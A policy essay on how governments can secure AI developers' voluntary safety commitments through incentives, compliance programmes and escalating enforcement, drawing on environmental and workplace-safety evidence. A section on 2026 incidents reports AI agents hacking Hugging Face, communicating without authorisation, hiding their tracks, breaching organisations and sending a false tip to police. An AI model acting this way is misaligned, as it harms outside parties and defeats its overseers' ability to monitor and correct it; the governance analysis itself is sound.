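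Members got certificates and a mention in the agency's reports. They did not have to set their own target, and they could leave without penalty. The agency called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would not give members relief from inspections or pay extra attention to those who refused to join (Innes and Sam, 2008).

The EPA reported that releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early. That figure does not measure the programme's effect, because it includes cuts made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed, and cuts by companies that never joined. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much of the remaining cuts to credit to the programme.

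Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and accounted for members having chosen to join. They found that participation reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered members' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, so investors may have thought the effort worthwhile. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disputed that the programme had caused the decline.

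Vidovic and Khanna returned to the question in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011), which examined 2,034 individual plants whose parent companies had all joined. Some of the plants had also made their own commitment to the EPA. Emissions fell over the period, but a plant's own commitment had no detectable effect on them.

This result is narrower than it first appears, because the publicity went to the parent company, which counted as a member even if only one of its plants took part. A plant therefore gained almost nothing by committing itself, and the study mainly shows that a commitment without a reward achieves little. If parent companies met their pledges by cutting emissions at all their plants, the comparison would miss that improvement. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participants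 reduced releases faster than non-participants, but that the effect was weaker using data on which companies, rather than which plants, had joined. The programme probably had some effect, but a much smaller one than the EPA's headline figure implied.

The evidence for bad publicity as an incentive is stronger. Before 33/50 began, an advertisement named leading polluters, and the companies most prominent in it immediately went to the EPA with pledges, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Those pledges don't show that the companies cut pollution, but Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) measured employers' conduct. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had similar violations and fines, so the main difference between them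 was the press release.

Johnson found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. Managers in the pollution survey described earlier knew little about other companies' fines, so a press release may work partly because managers learn about the fines from it.

A regulator of AI developers should expect each announcement to have less effect, because reporters already cover the leading companies closely and their rivals follow the news. An announcement would matter most when it revealed something reporters could not find out, such as a skipped internal test.

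Awards are harder to assess. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety and a public leaderboard, and points to a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But that programme admits companies with low injury rates, so its members would have below-average rates even if joining had no effect. He also argues that companies cannot easily fake prestige, but a company may be able to earn it without having the safest model. As he notes, scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a leaderboard based on those tests could rank the most powerful model first.

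### Whether payment weakens a sense of duty

Paying companies to keep their safety commitments may lead them to see those commitments as optional. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine made them think of the extra time as something they had bought.

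The evidence from companies is weaker. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* studied about 12,000 plants, including what happened after 33/50 ended in 1995. While the programme ran, participants were more likely than other plants to prevent pollution at its source and to recycle or treat waste. Afterwards, they kept only their lead in recycling and treatment, and they shifted towards treatment. The reward evidently did not create a lasting habit of prevention. But if it had damaged an existing sense of duty, participants would be expected to do less prevention than plants that had never joined, and the study's main findings do not show this.

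Other results count against the objection. Facilities that received lower penalties for reporting themselves later had fewer accidents. The 33/50 plants that made commitments without a reward of their own did not cut emissions any faster, which suggests there was little sense of duty for a payment to weaken. Managers were not asked about their motives in any of these studies, so the question remains open.

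An AI developer may be more vulnerable than a chemical plant, because some of its staff care a great deal about safety. Arbel expects incentives to strengthen their position inside the company. That is plausible while the money lasts, but when a tax credit for outside testing expires, a finance director may ask why the company should continue the tests. A government can reduce this risk by paying only for work beyond the original promise, such as a second team of testers or publication of the full results.

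## Securing commitments with compliance-culture programmes

When outside testers ask for another month of testing, the decision may fall to a product manager who already has a launch date. A compliance-culture programme tries to change what that manager knows, who can overrule the manager, and what consequences the manager faces afterwards. It can influence decisions that inspectors never see, but it depends on the same leaders who want the product released.

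### The parts of a programme

The standard American list of programme parts comes from the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which advise judges on punishing companies convicted of crimes. The guidelines date from 1991. An amendment described in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004) tightened the criteria and gave them their own section. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), a company must take care to prevent and detect crime and must promote a culture of ethical conduct and commitment to the law. The detailed requirements adapt easily to a promise of outside testing:

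| Part | What the company does | What changes when the testers ask for another month |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Gives a named person authority, resources and direct access to the board | Someone outside the product team can hold the release. |
| Training | Teaches staff what the rules mean for their own jobs | The product manager knows that a half-finished test does not keep the promise. |
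| Internal checks | Monitors and audits its own conduct | The release needs a record showing that the testers finished. |
| Protected reporting | Lets staff raise concerns confidentially, without retaliation | An engineer who sees a shortened test can report it safely. |
| Pay and promotion | Rewards compliance and disciplines breaches | The manager does not lose a bonus by waiting. |
| Correction | Responds to breaches and changes the programme to prevent more | The next schedule gives the testers enough time. |

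Pay can undo the other parts of a compliance-culture programme. Suppose a manager gets a $200,000 bonus for releasing on time and loses $20,000 of it if someone discovers a skipped test. With a 50% chance of discovery, skipping the test costs the manager $10,000 on average and protects a $200,000 bonus. More training would not change this incentive. The company could instead pay the bonus only after the responsible officer confirms that the testers have finished, and then the manager would gain nothing by skipping the test.

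Promotion also matters, because staff notice whether a manager who delayed a release for safety reasons gets the next big project. Under the guidelines' commentary, reproduced in Justia's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2005), companies should hire and promote senior people who will uphold the programme.

Under the US federal sentencing guidelines, a company convicted of a crime can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme. The judge multiplies a base fine by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which depend on a culpability score. The score starts at five points, and an effective programme lowers it by three. With no other adjustments, this reduces the range for a $10 million base fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The company can lose this reduction if it delays reporting the crime without good reason.

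Judges have granted the credit to only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced since 1992, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022). About nine in ten had no programme. These figures are weak evidence about whether programmes work, because they exclude companies whose programmes prevented crime or led prosecutors not to charge them.

Breaking a voluntary safety promise is not in itself a federal crime, so the discount gives AI developers little direct reason to keep one. The guidelines are still a useful checklist, with a sensible warning against judging a programme by a single failure. In the text reproduced in VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. app. § 8B2.1* (2018), a programme must be "generally effective", but failing to prevent one offence does not necessarily mean that it isn't.

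### The case that programmes are cosmetic

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that rewarding companies for having compliance programmes can make matters worse. Courts and regulators struggle to tell a good programme from a convincing imitation, which costs less. A company that adopts the imitation gets a lighter penalty without improving its conduct, so the law deters it less than before.

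Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, described how this can happen without anyone planning to deceive. She studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil-rights law, which banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do. Many created special offices and written rules, which showed effort but did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked, so employers had helped to define what counted as obeying the law.

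AI developers could shape the law in the same way, since they wrote the first safety frameworks and American states now require such documents.

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) tested the assumption behind the sentencing discount by comparing large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace-safety violations. Companies with more extensive programmes did not have fewer violations, and the researchers suggested that some programmes might exist to deflect blame. But a company may start a programme because it has been breaking the law, which would hide any benefit in this comparison. Many ethics programmes also focus on issues such as bribery and conflicts of interest, so workplace safety is a demanding test of them.

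The chemical industry provides stronger evidence. Its American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes of practice on subjects such as pollution and plant safety, but for many years the association did not require anyone outside a member company to check whether it followed them.

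King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They found no sign that the programme had sped up members' environmental improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for companies having chosen to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equalled roughly four years of progress.

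The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents per hundred plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A likely reason for the difference is that much of the harm from pollution falls on people elsewhere, while an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers. The programme may have helped companies prevent accidents they already had reason to avoid.

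If the same is true of AI, a culture programme should do more for the security of model weights, which a developer wants to keep from its rivals, than for a promise to delay a profitable release. A government that sees good results on weight security should not assume that developers will also keep promises to delay releases.

The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover. The studies therefore show what happened when companies largely checked themselves, and are not grounds for dismissing the later version of the programme.

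### Programmes under outside pressure

Defenders of compliance programmes reply that the programmes work when someone outside the company is watching. One example is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. To be certified, a company must set up a management system and have an outside auditor check it, though the standard sets no limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities covered by air-pollution law. They found that joining ISO 14001 improved facilities' compliance with the law, even after adjusting for the kinds of facilities that joined. Potoski and Prakash suggest that facilities made the effort because the certificate had a good reputation with outsiders.

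The contrast with Responsible Care fits the view that outside checks explain the different results, but it doesn't prove it, because the two programmes also differed in membership and goals, and the studies measured different things. A facility can comply with its permit while releasing more pollution than a similar plant.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked more directly at outside pressure by studying American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

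Regular inspection and a specific threat can therefore have opposite effects on the same commitment. A company that promises to police itself because an official is threatening to fine it may do just enough to end the threat. Many AI promises came while governments were openly considering legislation, so this finding is a reason to check them early. The finding about companies that comply poorly is also discouraging, because governments would most like to reform those companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

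Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), they found that many had put only parts of a compliance system in place. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), they found that formal systems were associated with somewhat better management of compliance in practice, but so were managers' commitment, oversight and resources. The businesses described their own conduct, so the survey is better evidence of how they organise compliance than of how often they break the law.

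These results conflict less than they seem to. The workplace-safety comparison and the pollution results for Responsible Care support Krawiec. ISO 14001 and the Clean Air Act study support the reply that programmes work under outside pressure. The accident results support neither side fully, because they suggest that a programme with little outside checking can work when safety is also profitable. A promise to hold back a finished AI model has neither outside pressure nor profit behind it if outsiders cannot see the decision.

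### Signs of a working programme

An outsider can learn more from what happened when safety and sales conflicted than from an organisation chart.

| Sign | What would count as evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company delays releases on safety grounds. | Dated test results, the decision to wait, and what changed before release | The product may have been late anyway. |
| Bad news reaches the board. | Minutes showing that directors received an unwelcome result before the decision | Directors may receive the news and do nothing. |
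| Dissenters stay, and some get promoted. | Careers of people who formally objected to a release | People also leave for money, or stay because of it. |
| The responsible officer sometimes wins. | Releases that the officer stopped or changed | An officer who is never overruled may never object. |
| The company fixes causes. | A changed procedure, tested later by someone else | The company may dismiss one person and change nothing. |

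It is a bad sign when a company releases powerful models every few months without any conflict. If no test has ever delayed a release, either every model was ready on time or the tests do not affect the decision to release.

As with self-reporting, a step that requires a large sacrifice is better evidence than one that requires little, so a month's delay counts for more than a new safety committee. Timing also matters. A company that stops a project before reporters learn of a problem gives better evidence than one that stops it the week after.

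### OpenAI and Anthropic after the agent incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents with agents, AI systems that work on their own for long periods. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The agents also communicated without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website.

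The incidents do not by themselves show that either company's programme was decorative. The responses are more informative.

#### Delays

Both companies delayed valuable projects. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety-related work and more than 100 others were due to follow.

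These are good signs, with reservations. OpenAI's delay may have been partly ordinary quality control, since its customers might not have wanted a model that exceeded its instructions. Anthropic postponed the start of a project, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it would otherwise have been ready in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay. Both decisions followed months of bad publicity, so they fit the finding that companies keep commitments when others are watching. It is unknown whether either company would do the same with less public attention.

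Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He may reasonably prefer a rule that also binds his rivals, but his company is willing to try only a much shorter wait on its own.

#### Bad news

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a report on how the agents had gone rogue. A company that wanted only to protect its image probably would not have done this. But the access was limited. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes disagreement inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. After a later pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company, METR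 said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees', including office space and internal tools, but told employees not to share the architectures (designs) of its models. OpenAI guards the same information. Both companies have an obvious commercial reason to do so, since the designs are valuable and could leak. But a design can also affect safety if it makes a model's reasoning harder for people to read, and an outsider who cannot discuss the design may learn of that problem late.

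Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the false police tip, which counts in its favour. It is less clear whether the whole board at either company sees unwelcome results before a release. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had discussed concerns about harder-to-monitor designs with one board member and a senior executive. This shows that he could reach a director, but not that the board had a regular way of hearing from people like him.

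#### Dissenters

On 1 October OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders.

OpenAI asked to see the three researchers' phones while investigating a leak about its model designs. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved for this purpose, to talk to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A company needs to protect its secrets, and disappearing messages make that harder. OpenAI said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and an executive told staff that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

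The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak's job included working with METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help with its inquiry. All three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and a spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

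The public evidence does not settle who is right. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and a disputed dismissal is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended. But the firings can damage the programme whatever they intended. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If that is true, OpenAI has a problem to fix even if it was entitled to dismiss all three.

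OpenAI's earlier record makes the concern more serious. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes Jan Leike, who co-led the team promised a fifth of the company's computing power, as saying when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports a former employee's estimate later that year that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI replaced its head of catastrophic risk management in July 2024 and that his successor had left the role by April 2025. OpenAI then moved oversight to a committee whose leadership rotates every year. The company said this would balance experience with fresh views. However, a leader with a one-year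 term may find it harder to stand up to a permanent executive.

However, the fired researchers claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If so, many people who openly disagreed with the company's pace were still working there.

Anthropic also lost a prominent researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned after METR's report on OpenAI's agents and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He left by choice, so his case does not raise the same question about retaliation, but it does show that at least one dissenter preferred to leave. Some of OpenAI's former safety staff, including Leike, had moved to Anthropic, which suggests that they trusted it more at the time, but they joined before it withdrew its pledge to pause. Anthropic has had no similar public dispute over firings, which is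 mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if outsiders knew how often its staff had objected to a release and what happened to those who did.

### Protecting people who report

A company can silence people without firing them. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public.

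The letter identified a gap in ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal conduct. The gap matters for voluntary commitments because it may be legal for a company to skip a test that it had only promised to run. An employee who reveals the broken promise could then be in more legal trouble than the company.

Laws that make frameworks binding reduce this problem, because departing from a framework becomes illegal. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety reports and to share the reports with directors and senior officers at least every three months. Its special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed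 eligibility. A product engineer who discovers a skipped test may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. *United States* (Tam) reports that Connecticut has passed a law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

Even a well-written law is hard to use when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

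A company can take steps in advance to make such disputes easier to resolve. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may communicate with outside evaluators. A company could approve a secure messaging tool for this and list the subjects that staff may not discuss. It could also have someone who does not report to the chief executive review any decision to dismiss a safety employee before it takes effect, and give the employee written reasons. These steps would also protect the company, because it could show that it had enforced a rule everyone knew about. If the reviewer never disagrees with management, outsiders should suspect that the review is cosmetic too.

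## Combining the three and deciding when to escalate

A government can combine direct rules, incentives and compliance-culture programmes to secure the same commitment, but the order matters. American factories that had promised to police themselves followed through more often when regulators inspected them regularly, but less often when regulators explicitly threatened them. This is a reason to tell companies about the penalties but use them only when a company gives cause.

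Responsive regulation is the best-known method for doing this. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe a regulator that starts gently and becomes harsher only if the company does not cooperate. In their example, the regulator

1. tries to persuade the company,
2. sends a warning letter,
3. imposes a civil fine,
4. brings a criminal prosecution,
5. shuts the plant or suspends its licence,
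6. revokes the licence permanently.

They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the base, with persuasion. Once the company corrects itself, the regulator moves back down to persuasion and forgives the earlier breach.

The case for starting with persuasion rests largely on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Managers often spent a lot of money to comply even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating such people as cheats insults them and makes them less cooperative. But managers who care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The same manager may act from duty one month and for profit the next, so a regulator usually has to try persuasion to find out whether it will work.

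Chester Bowles concluded from his time at the American price-control agency in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impressions, but they suggest why penalties also influence companies that are never penalised.

Starting gently also helps inspectors get information. Coal-mine safety directors and heads of nursing sometimes took a friendly inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. They had less reason to talk to an inspector who arrived looking for someone to punish, and would also have had less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone, because informants partly hope to avoid punishment themselves.

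### The repeated game

John Scholz, who also worked on the study of factory injuries described earlier, reached the same advice without assuming that managers have a conscience. He modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both do worse if both try it. The following figures, which are invented, show what the company pays at each release:

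| | The regulator persuades | The regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the safety tests | $100 million | $250 million |
| The company skips them | $0 | $150 million |

The tests would cost the company $100 million in delay, and punishment would cost it $150 million in fines and extra inspections. If the company and the regulator deal with each other only once, the company saves $100 million by skipping the tests, whatever the regulator does. The regulator expects this and punishes. The company then pays $150 million and the public gets no tests, although the company could have run them for $100 million.

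Repetition changes the result if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the company's last move. Skipping the tests now saves $100 million but brings a $150 million punishment at the next release. If *w* is the chance that there will be a next release under the same regulator, the company does better to run the tests when

*w* × $150 million > $100 million, or *w* > 67%

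The regulator has to forgive as reliably as it punishes. If it kept punishing a company that had resumed testing, the company would pay $250 million instead of $150 million and would have no reason to keep testing.

An established developer that expects to release models for years is well above 67%, but a start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds may be below it. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking company that the regulator will deal with only once, and that some managers resent the government so much that no fine will change their behaviour. For those managers, the regulator needs a measure that prevents harm even if the threat of it doesn't deter them, such as taking away the company's licence.

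### Why a severe last step strengthens the mild ones

Suppose a company refuses to run a test that costs *C*. There is a chance *q* that the regulator will go on to the next step, a fine of *F*. If nothing comes after the fine, the company can pay it and still skip the test. The fine works only if

*q* × *F* > *C*

Now suppose that a much worse measure, such as a ban on selling the model, will certainly follow if the company ignores the fine. The company will then give in once it has been fined, and pay for the test as well as the fine. Running the test at the start is cheaper if

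*q* × (*F* + *C*) > *C*

For a test that costs $100 million, the smallest fine that works is:

| Chance that the regulator goes on to the fine | With a sales ban behind the fine | With nothing behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11 million | $111 million |
| 75% | $33 million | $133 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |

The ban reduces the necessary fine by the whole cost of the test, even though the regulator never uses the ban. The fine then only has to outweigh the chance that the regulator gives up. The table also shows that a regulator that follows through on escalation 90% of the time needs about a ninth of the fine that one following through half the time needs.

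The calculation assumes that the company believes the regulator would impose the ban. Braithwaite points out in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that an agency whose only real power is drastic may find it politically impossible to use. A broadcasting regulator whose only penalty is taking a station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach. It needs smaller penalties for ordinary cases, which also make the drastic one look fairer if the regulator ever uses it.

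Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks but relied on quiet persuasion. Braithwaite called such agencies "Benign Big Guns". Their existence fits the theory, but the data could not show whether they achieved more than other regulators, and he presented the idea as tentative.

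### Evidence for mixing measures

The main comparison of single and mixed measures is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. Laws and punishments had no significant effect on companies when used alone. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect, but not in every type of study. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

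A 2014 review by largely the same researchers as the 2021 one, and also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, gives a sense of how large the effects are. These are its averages for companies, from studies that compared them at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Effect sizes pooled | Type of figure | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
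| Laws | 5 | Difference | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punishments | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punishments | 5 | Difference | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The two types of figure use different scales, since a difference compares two groups in standard deviations and a correlation runs from −1 to 1. The correlation for combined measures is statistically significant but small, at 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. Regulatory policy appears to have a strong effect in one set of studies but no useful effect in a larger set.

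"Several measures together" is also a misleading label. In the 2014 review, it often meant that a researcher had combined several survey answers into one score, such as how likely managers thought an inspection or a prosecution was. The figures do not come from regulators adding one measure to another and observing the effect. The review also left out companies' own ethics training and compliance programmes, so it cannot show whether a culture programme has any effect beyond that of a fine.

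The researchers later became more cautious. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used the same project to warn against pooling studies of a loosely defined subject. For example, price-fixing and oil spills are both corporate crimes, but an average across them may not describe either accurately. 3ie, an organisation that catalogues and rates research reviews, gives Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence rating of "Low" and *Corporate Crime Deterrence* a rating of "High", without reasons in either entry. The higher rating does not mean that the underlying studies are strong. A summary of *Corporate Crime Deterrence* in the US Justice Department's library describes the quality of the evidence as low and several findings as contradictory.

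Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, found the 2016 conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data, though they also support his own theory. He said the results do not show which mixture works or how to combine punishment with persuasion. A review of corruption in government, *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (2021), likewise found that combined measures worked better than single ones. It also found controls and penalties more effective than reforms of organisation and culture. The review drew on laboratory and field experiments, which are better evidence of cause, but it covered officials, not companies.

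### Evidence for escalation

Mixing measures differs from escalating from one to the next. The best evidence on escalation comes from American air-pollution law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency lists the worst offenders as high-priority violators and subjects them to more inspections and larger fines.

In a 2019 working version of their study, Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that went on the list in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. In 2012 it had another small release, of a kind it had had before, and this time the fine was twice as large. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring, and in 2013 the regulator returned it to ordinary scrutiny.

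Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer used more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what inspections, fines, listing and new equipment cost each plant. They simulated a system in which every violator faced the same fines, regardless of its history. The published version of their paper, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), estimates that abolishing escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its existing level would require 519% more in fines.

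Escalation saves so much in the simulation because compliance costs differ between plants and the regulator cannot see which plants face higher costs. Escalation lets the regulator leave a plant alone if a mild response is enough, and save the large fines for plants that still have not invested. According to the working version, making fines rise even more steeply would have changed little. These results come from a model of how plants weigh future costs, and no regulator has tested them by abolishing escalation. They are also averages over thousands of plants, so they are a weak guide to what any one of six AI developers would do.

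Officials with more discretion often do not follow the theory. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how they and an enforcement agency had reacted to each other during an investigation. They found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened. Where it did, they found slight evidence that it improved conduct, but none that it improved attitudes. A version closer to restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm, had clearer effects on attitudes but not on conduct. Conduct matters more when a safety test is needed by a particular date.

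Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed, interviewed and surveyed people involved in food inspection for *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*. They found that inspectors handled similar cases differently. Businesses also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be, so a gentle first step may not feel gentle to the company. *Responsive regulation (4)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020), a summary of the research, concludes that officials need written guidance or training, because otherwise escalation can become inconsistent or turn into favouritism.

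Together, these studies favour a ladder with written triggers and dates over one that depends on an official's judgement of a company's attitude. The American system worked in the simulation partly because plants could predict what would happen to repeat offenders.

### A ladder for publishing safety tests

Suppose a developer has promised to publish the results of its safety tests before it releases a model. Suppose also that a law requires 30 days' notice of each release and lets the regulator fine the company or suspend sales. A ladder could look like this:

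| Step | Trigger | Measure | Deadline | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 21 days before release, the company has no full draft of the results. | An official asks the responsible executive why, and offers help. | 7 days | The company shows a full draft or postpones the release. |
| Warning | 14 days before release, there is still no draft. | A letter to the board sets out the remaining steps and their dates. | Release day | The company does either of these things and explains the cause in writing. |
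| Public notice | The company releases the model without the results. | The regulator announces the breach, and government agencies stop buying the model. | 5 days after release | The company publishes the results. Purchases resume once an outsider has checked them. |
| Fine | The results are still missing 5 days after release. | The company owes $5 million for each day since release. | 15 days after release | The daily fine stops on publication. Extra scrutiny ends after two releases with results on time. |
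| Suspension | The results are still missing 15 days after release. | The company must stop selling the model. | None | Sales resume once the company has published the results and an outsider has checked them. |

This ladder uses all three approaches. Persuasion and the warning depend on the company's compliance culture, because they work only if the executive can delay a release and the board hears about the problem. The public notice is an incentive, since it hurts the company's reputation and sales. The fine and the suspension enforce a direct rule.

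The ladder starts before the release because the promise matters most then. If it started on release day, a company could put the model on sale and finish the tests while officials were still writing letters. In the earlier example, avoiding a four-week delay was worth $100 million, or about $3.6 million a day. The daily fine is higher than that so that a company loses money by waiting to publish. American air-pollution fines follow a similar principle, with one part for the seriousness of the violation and another for what the plant gained by it.

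Suppose the company ignores the warning and starts a four-week test on release day. By day 15 it owes $75 million and has to stop selling the model for the 13 days left in the test. If all of the company's $65 billion in annual revenue comes from the model, the suspension costs it about $178 million a day, or $2.3 billion in total, whereas waiting four weeks would have cost $100 million.

A company that publishes four days late pays no fine and keeps about $14 million of its gain. A regulator could accept this once, to leave room for honest mistakes, and start with the fine if the company is late again within a year. It should also skip the early steps if a company has faked its results or if the model is causing serious harm, because persuasion makes sense for a company that might correct itself in time.

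### Where the ladder breaks

#### The steps take too long

The ladder above takes 36 days from the first phone call to the suspension. Many regulators would need longer. If each of the four steps before suspension took 60 days, they would take 240 days in total. By then, a developer that released a model every two months would have four newer models on sale and might be about to retire the one in question.

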